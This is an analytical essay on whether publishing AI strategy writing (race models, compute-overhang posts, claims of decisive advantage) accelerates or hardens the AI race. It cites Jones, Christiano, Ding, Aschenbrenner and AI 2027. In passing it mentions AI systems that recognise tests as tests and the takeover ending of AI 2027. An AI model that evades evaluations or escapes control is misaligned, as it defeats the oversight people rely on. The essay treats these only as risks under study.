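The effect of the delay depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace even with a very short delay, and if it is high enough, they can sustain one however long the delay. In between, they can sustain one only if the delay is short enough. According to the paper, firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps to evaluators who work inside the company. Openness only makes restraint possible, though, because racing by both firms remains an equilibrium at every delay.

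Two months earlier, the same economists had reached a less clear-cut result in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In their model, each firm keeps advancing its technology until it stops for good, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If firms learn too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind a rival that had not yet noticed. This equilibrium disappears if firms learn quickly enough.

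But if each firm also suspects its rival of being a type that never stops, faster news can at first make things worse at middling levels of trust. Each firm loses little by waiting until the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when news travels even faster.

These results are about a different kind of information. Armstrong and Emery-Xu ask what happens when rivals learn how capable the other is before they choose, whereas Fudenberg and Koh ask what happens when rivals can see whether the other is keeping to a slower pace. A public tracker of chip purchases and training runs could help rivals see whether the other is keeping to that pace. A single estimate in an essay that B is eight months behind A is information about capability, and it soon goes out of date. This difference seems to explain much of the apparent conflict between the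 models, though no single model includes both effects.

The models give more consistent results for the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a decision about when to deploy, and finds that verifying AI research slows the race during development but adds instability at the final "breakout" stage. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that openness is worst late in a race, when a small lead settles the outcome.

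In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player went on to win or tie. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

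The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis. Participants who were behind also took more risks and those who were ahead took fewer, but this pattern was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

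If the pattern is real, it casts some doubt on the reassuring half of the theory, in which a laggard who learns that it is far behind gives up and plays safe. People who saw themselves falling behind seem to have done the opposite. However, the experiment is not a direct test, because the setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, whereas in the models a disaster hits everyone. The researchers also varied only the size of the risk, not what the players knew, so we can't tell how the same people would have behaved without seeing the score.

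### Publication as a move in the race

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) comes closest to modelling publication itself. In its model, a laboratory has found proof that its AI has a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves. It contains no technical details or performance figures, but laboratories that find such dangers tend to be advanced. A rival can therefore infer that this laboratory is probably advanced, and may speed up to avoid falling behind.

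In Ding's example, outsiders give laboratories a moderate reward for issuing a warning. Of the laboratories with a finding to warn about, 70 per cent are advanced, and the rival wants to speed up only if it puts the chance that the sender is advanced at 60 per cent or more. If the rival always sped up after a warning, most advanced laboratories would keep quiet, because they have more to lose than other laboratories when a rival speeds up. Only about 44 per cent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. The rival therefore speeds up after about 61 per cent of warnings. Even so, the warnings reduce the risk of an accident slightly, by 0.024 percentage points.

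Whether warnings raise or lower the risk of an accident depends on the size of the reward. With no reward, laboratories issue fewer warnings, the rival speeds up after only 11 per cent of them, and the risk falls by 0.020 points. Of the reward sizes, one about half as large as in the example lowers the risk most, by 0.039 points. But if outsiders nearly double the reward in the example, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the risk rises by 0.077 points. Adding a confidential channel works much better than changing the reward. If the reward stays as it was in the example but laboratories can also report privately to a smaller group of defenders, some of the advanced laboratories do so, the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, and the reduction in risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.159 points. The parameters are invented, so the directions of these effects matter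 more than their sizes.

There is a little evidence that companies react to news of progress elsewhere. Ding cites OpenAI's own report that it launched a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This doesn't show that a safety warning has ever had the same effect, and Ding says we can't tell from public records whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model changed OpenAI's release schedule.

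Ding also proves that when a laboratory's only gain from a warning is protection against an accident that would hurt it too, its decision to warn means the protection outweighs the added danger, because the laboratory gives something up to issue the warning and is harmed by any pursuit that follows. This reassurance does not extend to people who write about strategy. An analyst at a think tank gains readers and standing from a striking paper, and loses no lead in the race if a foreign laboratory speeds up. In Ding's terms, that analyst looks more like the laboratory with the large outside reward, whose decision to speak is no evidence that speaking is safe.

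## Does writing about a compute overhang bring the jump forward?

In the race models, a country never becomes safer just by learning that it already has the chips for a much larger training run. In these models, the country acts on the news at once, but real companies and governments may already know, may not believe it, or may take years to respond. How much an analyst's paper speeds up their response depends partly on the kind of overhang it describes.

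### Three meanings of "overhang"

In the plainest sense, a compute overhang is a gap between the largest model anyone has trained and the largest that someone could afford to train. Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, claimed in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020) that such a gap existed. The claim can be true even if nobody owns idle chips, as long as some company has the money and can find a supplier. A reader with a large budget can act on it by approving a larger training run, and a government can act on it by pooling chips that its companies hold separately.

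The term can also refer to how little computing a trained model needs to run. In a comment on Jones's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern called this the "neural net overhang". Training a powerful network takes millions of times more computing than using it, so anyone with enough hardware to create a human-level AI already has enough to run many copies. Jones estimated that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, could write about 500 pages for a dollar. At that price, the $5 million spent on computing to train it would buy 2.5 billion pages.

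The number of AI copies can grow faster than the stock of chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reported in its *Data Insights* in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. According to a reply to *Taboo compute overhang*, the first human-level AI's algorithms will probably use hardware inefficiently, so better ones could get far more intelligence out of the same chips.

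An analysis of cheap copies is of little use to someone with no prospect of getting a powerful model. It is useful to a company about to finish training one, and to a thief, who could run a stolen model without paying to train it. It also gives a model's owner a reason to spend more on security.

The third meaning is hardware that accumulates during a pause. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years but let companies keep buying chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. If companies kept building at the pace that growth requires, the first run after the ban could be up to 25 times as large as the last one before it. If they also stopped buying chips, a later buyer would benefit only from cheaper hardware. The amount of computing AI chips provide for the same money has grown by 49 per cent a year,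 so after two years a given budget would buy about 2.2 times as much.

That calculation would help negotiators, because it shows that a pause should cover chips as well as training. But a government inside the agreement could use it to estimate how much it would gain by leaving first. Some people who oppose any pause have also cited it.

### Andy Jones's warning

Jones published his post in July 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared. He worried that the world could already build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-3, and that GPT-3 would prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects 100 times larger within months.

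Jones's argument was mostly about money. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital projects. A model 100 times larger might cost $1 billion or more, about 1 per cent of that spending. Waymo, the driverless car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that he thought was much further from market.

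Jones also thought computing could become cheaper. A petaflop/s-day (a quadrillion operations a second for a day) cost about $1,000 in the usual estimate, which used the price of data-centre chips, but would cost about $25 at the price of a consumer graphics card. He treated $25 as a lower limit and suspected other bottlenecks would keep anyone from reaching it.

Jones listed several possible obstacles. Connecting 500,000 chips is much harder than connecting 500. GPT-3 had needed chips worth about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a single project 100 times larger would need a whole quarter's sales, and several at once could exhaust the supply. A more basic doubt was whether larger models would keep improving as predictably. Before GPT-3, researchers had found that language models improve predictably with more computing, but they expected the pattern to break down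 at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days. A commenter pointed out that GPT-3 had already used about 3,600. Jones suspected that the limit came from the short texts used in that research, but he was not sure.

The post was a warning, but much of it could also have been used to argue for investment. Jones wrote that a larger project only needed technology executives to "stop thinking of natural language processing as cutesy blue-sky research". When a commenter suggested a 30 per cent chance that Google was right to hold back, Jones answered that a company would be mad not to bet a billion dollars on the other 70 per cent. Under Bostrom's categories the post is an idea hazard, and arguably also an attention hazard, since every figure was public and Jones had only put them together.

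### Was it hazardous to promote the post?

Readers first raised this worry about a comment by Gwern. He had argued that Google's two AI laboratories had the money to overtake OpenAI but lacked the conviction to try, because they did not believe that simply making models larger would work. One reader asked whether the comment should get much attention, since it was in effect a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with OpenAI. Another replied that any executive could wonder why a competitor had something his own company lacked, and that OpenAI's product was stronger evidence than any comment. A third was less reassured. Most carmakers had been slow to switch to electric cars even though they had been able to see for 15 years that these were the future, so an obvious idea can still need a push before anyone acts on it.

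By then, the technology site Slashdot had reprinted the opening paragraphs of Jones's post, on 28 July 2020, and many of the replies there dismissed GPT-3 as hype. Readers of Hacker News had also discussed the post.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, then "curated" the post, which meant recommending it to more of the site's readers. He said he had been a little concerned about promoting the idea of an overhang, but had talked to people and decided the post added little risk. Jones himself asked Habryka what had convinced him.

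Habryka gave several reasons for curating the post. He thought the view was already fairly widespread among people in machine learning, so keeping it from a few more would make little difference, while a good write-up could create common knowledge that would help people coordinate. He also thought Jones had stressed safety more than the next person to write about the subject probably would. Curation would mainly reach readers who cared about safety, and since the post had already spread elsewhere, not curating it would mostly put them at a disadvantage.

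The last reason is a good one for curating the post, but it doesn't help an author decide whether to publish, because it depends on someone having already published. The point about common knowledge is more debatable. Common knowledge lets people who want to slow down find one another, but it also lets each company see that its rivals have noticed the same opportunity. Habryka was probably right that most LessWrong readers wanted to slow down, but some of the post's readers came from elsewhere.

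Nine months later, a commenter observed that nobody had announced a project using anywhere near 100 times GPT-3's computing. Google had built a model with many times more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but parameter count is a different measure from computing. Jones agreed that events had fallen well short of his fears and called his own post "pretty 'shrill'". He still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a project ten times larger than GPT-3 within 18 months of the post, but thought a hundredfold one very unlikely by then. Persuading people with large budgets had proved much harder than he expected, and he was "not unhappy about this".

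Jones also said that one of his mistakes was assuming his alarm at GPT-3 was typical. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to move into AI safety because of it. This weakens Habryka's first reason, because if few people had reacted as Jones did, Jones's conclusion may have been news to more readers than Habryka assumed. It also suggests that the post was less likely to move them.

### What happened to training runs

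Projects 100 times larger than GPT-3 have since arrived. GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI. The Grok 4 estimate is from Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

| Model | Released or announced | Operations in training | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
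| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,500 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |

Most of these estimates are rough, and Epoch AI grades its figures for GPT-4 and Gemini as low-precision. Jones expected such projects within months, but the first model to pass 100 times GPT-3's training compute was apparently Gemini 1.0 Ultra, more than three years later.

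In figures updated in November 2026, Epoch AI found that training compute for leading language models had doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, or grown about fivefold a year, and that the trend among the top five models had risen about 10,000-fold. At fivefold a year, compute grows about elevenfold in 18 months and takes just under three years to grow a hundredfold. Jones's revised guess was therefore close to the long-run trend, and his original guess was far above it.

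The growth was uneven between models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT generation was roughly 100 times larger than the last until GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. Continuing the pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ operations, not counting any later refinement.

Jones was right that companies could afford far more. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is almost ten times Jones's $1 billion, though it covers everything the company runs rather than one model.

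We can't tell from any of this what the post caused, because its readers had also seen GPT-3, and some had used it. OpenAI already believed in larger models before Jones wrote. Two years later Gwern reported that both of Google's laboratories had moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020, but OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper that month, two months before the post. The trend would look the same whether Jones or GPT-3 had persuaded the executives.

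The figures are also too imprecise to show an effect of plausible size. Epoch AI gives a range of four- to sixfold annual growth. A hundredfold increase takes about 40 months at the lower rate and 31 at the higher, so we couldn't detect whether a post had brought it forward by a few weeks. Growth was slower than Jones predicted, but that does not show that his post was harmless, because growth might have been slower still without it. Better evidence would be a memo or an interview in which someone who approved a large training run explained the decision.

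Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that a large amount of the world's AI computing power was still not being used by the top AI companies. If their share keeps growing, they may absorb much more of it within a few years, and could then expand only about as fast as the world makes chips. A paper on pooling computing power therefore describes a larger opportunity today than it would after that point.

### Christiano's dry tinder

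In Jones's story, an overhang is dangerous because someone may suddenly use it. That could be a reason to keep quiet about it, or to use it up early, while the resulting AI is still weak.

Paul Christiano made a version of the second argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and had to decide how much to publish. The team was working on language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step. Christiano thought it should share its tests, its results and frank descriptions of what agents could and couldn't do, even though this might attract investment.

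He meant an overhang of effort. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into good agents, a little extra work could later produce a large jump. He called such neglected potential "dry tinder". As the rewards rose, investment would surge and developers would quickly make all the easy improvements. Making some of those improvements now would leave fewer for later.

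Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He also thought that later days were worth more, because once AI is powerful, researchers can study systems like the dangerous ones and governments take notice. He estimated that a day of technical safety work at that stage would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and he expected the value of a day of policy work to double several times.

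By his reasoning, if speeding up by a day now gives back r days later, and each of those is worth v days now, the net gain is rv − 1 days. With r at 0.5 and v at 2, the gain is zero, which fits his description of himself as ambivalent. With r still at 0.5 and v at 4, the world gains the equivalent of one day now. With r at 0.1, v would have to exceed 10 for speeding up to be worthwhile.

Christiano thought the main benefit of sharing was a better understanding of what AI systems can do. Developers who underestimate their systems will guard them poorly and may rely on tests that the systems can recognise as tests, and governments respond largely to what AI can visibly do. He believed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from the acceleration.

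He had reasons to think that harm would be small. The people most eager to build larger models were already pushing hard and running short of chips and trained staff, so exciting a few more people would add little. They also knew the models well from daily use, so published test results mainly informed outsiders. He doubted that any single disclosure mattered much to the discovery of new methods, since several people had independently found, within two months of GPT-3's release, that it did better when it reasoned in steps.

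Christiano strongly discouraged anyone from working on agents as a way to improve safety by accelerating AI. In a footnote, he imagined humanity training GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more computers that were each worse. He thought this would have lowered the risk, because AI would have been using a much larger share of the world's hardware, making further growth harder. But by 2023 he thought acceleration was harmful on balance, because society had finally begun to adapt to the AI it had.

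In another footnote, Christiano says that how much progress slows later depends on which area is sped up now. Speeding up all AI progress by a day must, on average, cause no later slowdown. Speeding up neglected areas causes some, and Christiano thought software was among them. He estimated that the figure for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware was well below zero, meaning that a day gained there eventually puts AI progress more than a day ahead. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether a paper on overhangs leads readers to use existing chips or to build more factories.

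His confidence about who learns from publication is also better justified for AI companies than for states. The government of a country that trails in AI may be one of the outsiders who learn from a clear report, and it may have the power to pool the country's chips. For such a government, the same information both improves policy and speeds up the race.

### Critics of the trade

Critics on LessWrong objected that the harm from such a trade is certain but the benefit is not. Progress now leaves less time to prepare, whereas the half day comes back only if several assumptions hold. One critic argued that closing an overhang early would clearly be good only if somebody was almost certain to close it anyway and closing it early had no other effects, such as attracting more money through impressive demonstrations or teaching developers something new through extra months of practice. The critic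 also imagined a world in which the overhang was the only thing holding back human-level AI, so that closing it sooner would bring the danger sooner.

Another objection was that even a small push compounds. That assumes exponential progress, under which a sudden doubling brings every later milestone forward by only one doubling time. Epoch AI puts the doubling time at 5.2 months, so Jones's post would have had to double the size of the largest training runs to bring the hundredfold model forward by about five months, and one blog post is unlikely to have done that.

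The two sides interpret the history of step-by-step reasoning differently. The critics pointed out that for a few years the method was known mainly to a small circle of hobbyists, and that companies began training models to use it once it became widely known. They concluded that its obscurity had delayed the companies. Christiano thought it had spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the method did not yet work very well. The critics' account would be a better argument for silence if anyone could show that companies didn't know about the method during those years, but according to Christiano, people at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained GPT-3.

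Some critics also doubted that the extra days later would be useful. If nobody has a workable plan for what to do when dangerous abilities appear, a clearer view of them may not help, and it would be better to work on limits now. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer with a calculation, because if it is right, v, the value of a later day, is close to or below the value of a day now. Christiano's trade would then lose time without gaining anything in return. He expected most safety researchers to side with him on sharing. Ajeya Cotra later surveyed people in the field about the risk of acceleration.

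The LessWrong writer yams put the burden of proof on anyone who uses an overhang to justify speeding up AI, because the argument conveniently supports what companies want to do anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and call racing for this reason suicidal in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

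Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument that no single breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of fast copies if the smartest AI always needs most of the world's computing power. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual for those living through it but quick by the standards of evolution, and other animals had no time to adapt. Similarly, an AI that filled the world's data centres might discover better algorithms and chips, and soon there could be a thousand much faster AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares see plenty of room for such efficiency gains, because a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

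They also point out that training a model ties up much hardware, which becomes free to run copies as soon as training ends. Racing to use up spare hardware on training would therefore create spare capacity for running copies. In Christiano's 2012 example, a model needs much of the available hardware even to run, so the example is less reassuring if running a model needs little hardware.

They argue that, even without thresholds, meeting a series of smarter AIs as early as possible would not teach anyone how to make AI care about what its designers intend. Christiano would dispute part of this, because he expected researchers to learn a lot from studying more capable systems. The disagreement depends largely on whether people would survive the next jump. An earlier, smaller jump may leave survivors better prepared for the one after, but if nobody survives, the time lost by bringing the jump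 forward can't be recovered later.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the overhang argument in 2023 as a reason to move quickly, and then set out to build far more computing hardware. More hardware enlarges the stock that a later breakthrough could use, so his actions conflicted with the argument, though that does not make the argument wrong. Jones and Habryka worried that an executive would learn from the post that a larger project was affordable. The episode reveals a risk they did not discuss, which is that an executive who already wants a larger project can use such writing as a reason to call it safe. An author who warns that hardware would accumulate during a pause can make this harder by calculating, in the same paper, how much less would accumulate if the pause also covered chips.

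## Does publishing claims of decisive advantage harden the race?

Readers learn from a claim of decisive strategic advantage what they might lose if a rival builds advanced AI first, whereas a paper on compute overhangs shows them what they could build. Critics fear that such claims harden the race by making each government more determined to win and less willing to take precautions. But the claims may be true, and some of the best arguments against racing take them as a premise.

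### How the hardening would work

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The view assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or likely to race. A government that doubts any of these assumptions has much less reason to race.

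Suppose officials in Country A expect AGI soon but think of it as a valuable industry, like aircraft or medicines. They expect to lose exports if Country B builds it first. Then an analyst publishes a persuasive paper arguing that the first country to build AGI will dominate all the others. If the officials believe it, they now expect that coming second would mean being dominated by Country B. This raises enmity, the term in race models for how bad it is to lose to a rival, and risks the officials would never have taken to protect exports begin to look reasonable.

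So A spends more, loosens its safety rules and stops selling chips to B. Even if B had no plan to race, it may now start a crash programme. A's officials would then take that programme as proof that the analyst was right about decisive advantage, but B would have been just as alarmed by A's behaviour if AGI could never give anyone such an advantage. From then on, anyone in A who proposes a slower pace seems to be letting B win.

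Something like this last step happened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). President Trump rejected the idea and insisted that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Within days, the website UnHerd published Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). China's foreign ministry also dismissed the appeal, calling it "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute the ministry's response partly to fierce opposition to the United States containing China's economic development.

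According to a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China*, people in Washington and Silicon Valley warn that Chinese AI will erode American supremacy, while Beijing is convinced that falling behind would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's rise. The *Journal* reported that this mutual fear pushes leaders to set safety concerns aside. We would expect to see this if published claims of decisive advantage hardened the race, but it doesn't show that any publication caused the fear. Both governments had other reasons to be afraid, including American limits on chip sales.

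### Is the race a fiction?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, made an early case against talk of an AI race. They treated such talk as a danger separate from that of an actual race. It could crowd out careful discussion of how to govern AI, and it could help start a real race, in which competitors would cut corners on safety and conflict would become more likely. They wanted researchers to describe AI development in ways that encourage collaboration.

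In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh later made the stronger claim that the story that China is racing to superintelligence and plans to turn it into lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this claim in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and mostly agree. They observe that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They think some Americans who promote the story believe it and others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the government and would profit from competitive policies. Rendall and colleagues compare this with past cases in which groups in that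 position inflated foreign threats. They add that China may not be racing now but may feel compelled to start if the story takes hold.

People who publish warnings about the race can reply that the competition exists whether or not they write about it, and that they have a duty to prepare their own side. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, offers some evidence for the first claim, reporting that China is mobilizing to take the lead in AI and that people there regard the fear of losing control as an American problem. This does not contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh, because a country can want the world's best AI companies without believing that the first to build superintelligence will rule everyone else. The word "race" easily obscures that distinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race, because economic growth has no finish line, and that losing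 an AI race would be much less frightening if the winner did not gain a decisive advantage, since the loser could catch up.

The appeal to duty is also in tension with the claim that the race exists anyway. A warning does little harm or good if officials already know all about the race. If they don't, it may be valuable, but it may also change what they do. An author can resolve this tension only by arguing that different readers know different things, for example that rival governments understand the stakes while the author's own government does not.

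How much a country's beliefs about its rival affect its decision to race depends on what each side stands to gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better whether the rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0), so a country facing these payoffs will race whatever it reads about its rival's plans.

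In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Suppose we change one number, so that racing alone is worth only 2.5 because the rival might attack or the AI might escape control. Racing is now worth 2 + 0.5p, and holding back is better whenever p is above 0.8. A government that thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to hold back will hold back too. If a paper persuades it that the chance is only 70 per cent, it will race, and a rival that reasons the same way will then race as well.

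These values are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of their own numbers matters. But the comparison explains why people who oppose racing worry so much about talk of a race. Announcing that a rival is racing makes no difference to the decision whether to race if the prisoner's dilemma is the right model, but it can lead a side that would have held back to race if Katzke and Futerman are right.

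Researchers can test part of this by showing people different accounts of the competition and asking which policies they prefer. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran such an experiment in 2018 as part of a survey of American adults, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They gave randomly chosen groups different arguments about an AI arms race with China, including a nationalist case for staying ahead and a warning about the risk of war. Many respondents wanted both cooperation between the two countries and more American investment in military AI. If officials also see these policies as compatible, describing AI as a race may raise military spending without ruling out negotiations. But officials have advisers, budgets and intelligence reports, so they may respond differently from members of the public who read a few sentences.

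### Three publications and their official readers

Before blaming a publication for hardening the race, we would want to know whether officials read it, cited it, and then acted as the mechanism predicts. We would also want to know whether they would have done the same without it, which is usually the hardest question to answer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI hedge fund, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world was at stake. Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

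Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only that the essay "has reportedly been influential in US policy circles". The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), in *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰*, its retelling of a *Guardian* article, goes further and says that the Commission adopted Aschenbrenner's logic. The resemblance is striking, since Aschenbrenner had also called for a Manhattan Project, but the order of the two documents is weak evidence of influence. Others had used similar language before him. Samuel Hammond proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety in *Politico* in May 2023, and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote about a clash of AI superpowers in 2020. The Commission's job is to report on the national security implications of trade with China, so its members had reason to worry about Chinese technology without the essay. A commissioner's account of reading the essay, or a draft of the recommendation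 from before June 2024, would be much better evidence either way.

Aschenbrenner considered the risk that racing leaves too little time for safety, but replied that a healthy lead could help. The United States could "cash in" part of it to do extra work on alignment (making AI systems act as intended), and could set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would neither attack before the United States succeeded nor do unacceptable harm by resisting afterwards. It also assumes, they argue, that an American government would care about alignment once it was ahead. Aschenbrenner's answer also does not address the charge that his argument is self-fulfilling. A lead provides extra time for safety only if the effort to build it does not prompt a competitor to move faster than it otherwise would have.

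The Commission wrote its recommendation for Congress, so it had a more direct route to officials. The government's later actions only partly fit the mechanism. In 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan and said it was imperative that the United States and its allies win. But the government also loosened its export controls several times and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently been racing. Officials who were sure that the winner would dominate the world would probably not let China buy such chips.

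Safety policy has not moved in one direction either. A speaker in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion described 2025 as "kind of a dead year for safety" under Trump, but said that by spring 2026 the administration was trying to hold back an American model on safety grounds, which its own officials would have thought absurd a few weeks earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei praises the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Those steps came in the same month that Trump refused to slow down. Either the race has hardened less than the slogans suggest, or leaders determined to win still see a use for a hotline.

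There is better evidence that officials read *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026) says that millions of people have read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

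His answer is close to both what the mechanism predicts and what happens in the scenario. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a critique that calls *AI 2027* speculative science fiction, quotes a summary in which the American developers believe they must keep building more capable AI or "catastrophically lose to China". The scenario has two endings, and AI takes over in the one where the race continues. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant this as a warning, but a reader in government may remember the developers' reason for continuing better than the takeover that followed.

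Vance's earlier record suggests that he would have answered in much the same way without reading *AI 2027*. In February 2025, two months before it appeared, he told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The scenario clearly found readers, and Vance referred to it in public, but there is little sign that it changed his view on slowing down. It may have made him take the danger more seriously, but one interview isn't enough to tell.

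Kokotajlo's team predicted a race without endorsing one, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, but a forecast can influence readers and become self-fulfilling whatever its authors want. The team's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, partly addresses this problem. In it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement by AI, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. If officials take their expectations from scenarios, a plausible forecast of a deal could be useful for the same reason that a forecast of a race is hazardous, though both governments must believe in a deal for it to happen, while either can start a race alone.

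Chinese readers also follow this literature, so even American authors who write only for Congress should expect to be read in Beijing. 观察者网 reported Aschenbrenner's call for a Manhattan Project, and scholars at a Fudan University centre have analysed Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated pause. After Trump's remarks in September 2026, the state-run *Global Times* quoted Chinese experts who objected to a "simplistic winner-takes-all lens" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

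### Decisive advantage as a reason not to race

The claim that the winner takes everything can also be an argument against racing. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would let one state dominate all others, every other state has a reason to stop it by force before it succeeds. The more convincing the claim is, the more dangerous it is for a state to be seen pursuing superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that preventive war is especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. Such a promise is hard to make credible because nobody could force the state to keep it once it had AGI.

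Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" in an AI race: a country that races may lose to its rival, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. They take seriously several reasons to think war is unlikely. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to destroy a rival's AI programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and states might do so again if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

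The argument gives an American official a good reason not to race, but it may have a worse effect on a Chinese official. Its premise is that an American success would be intolerable to China, and it includes reasons why a state in that position might strike. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act was running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which suggested that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed that American companies were close to AGI.

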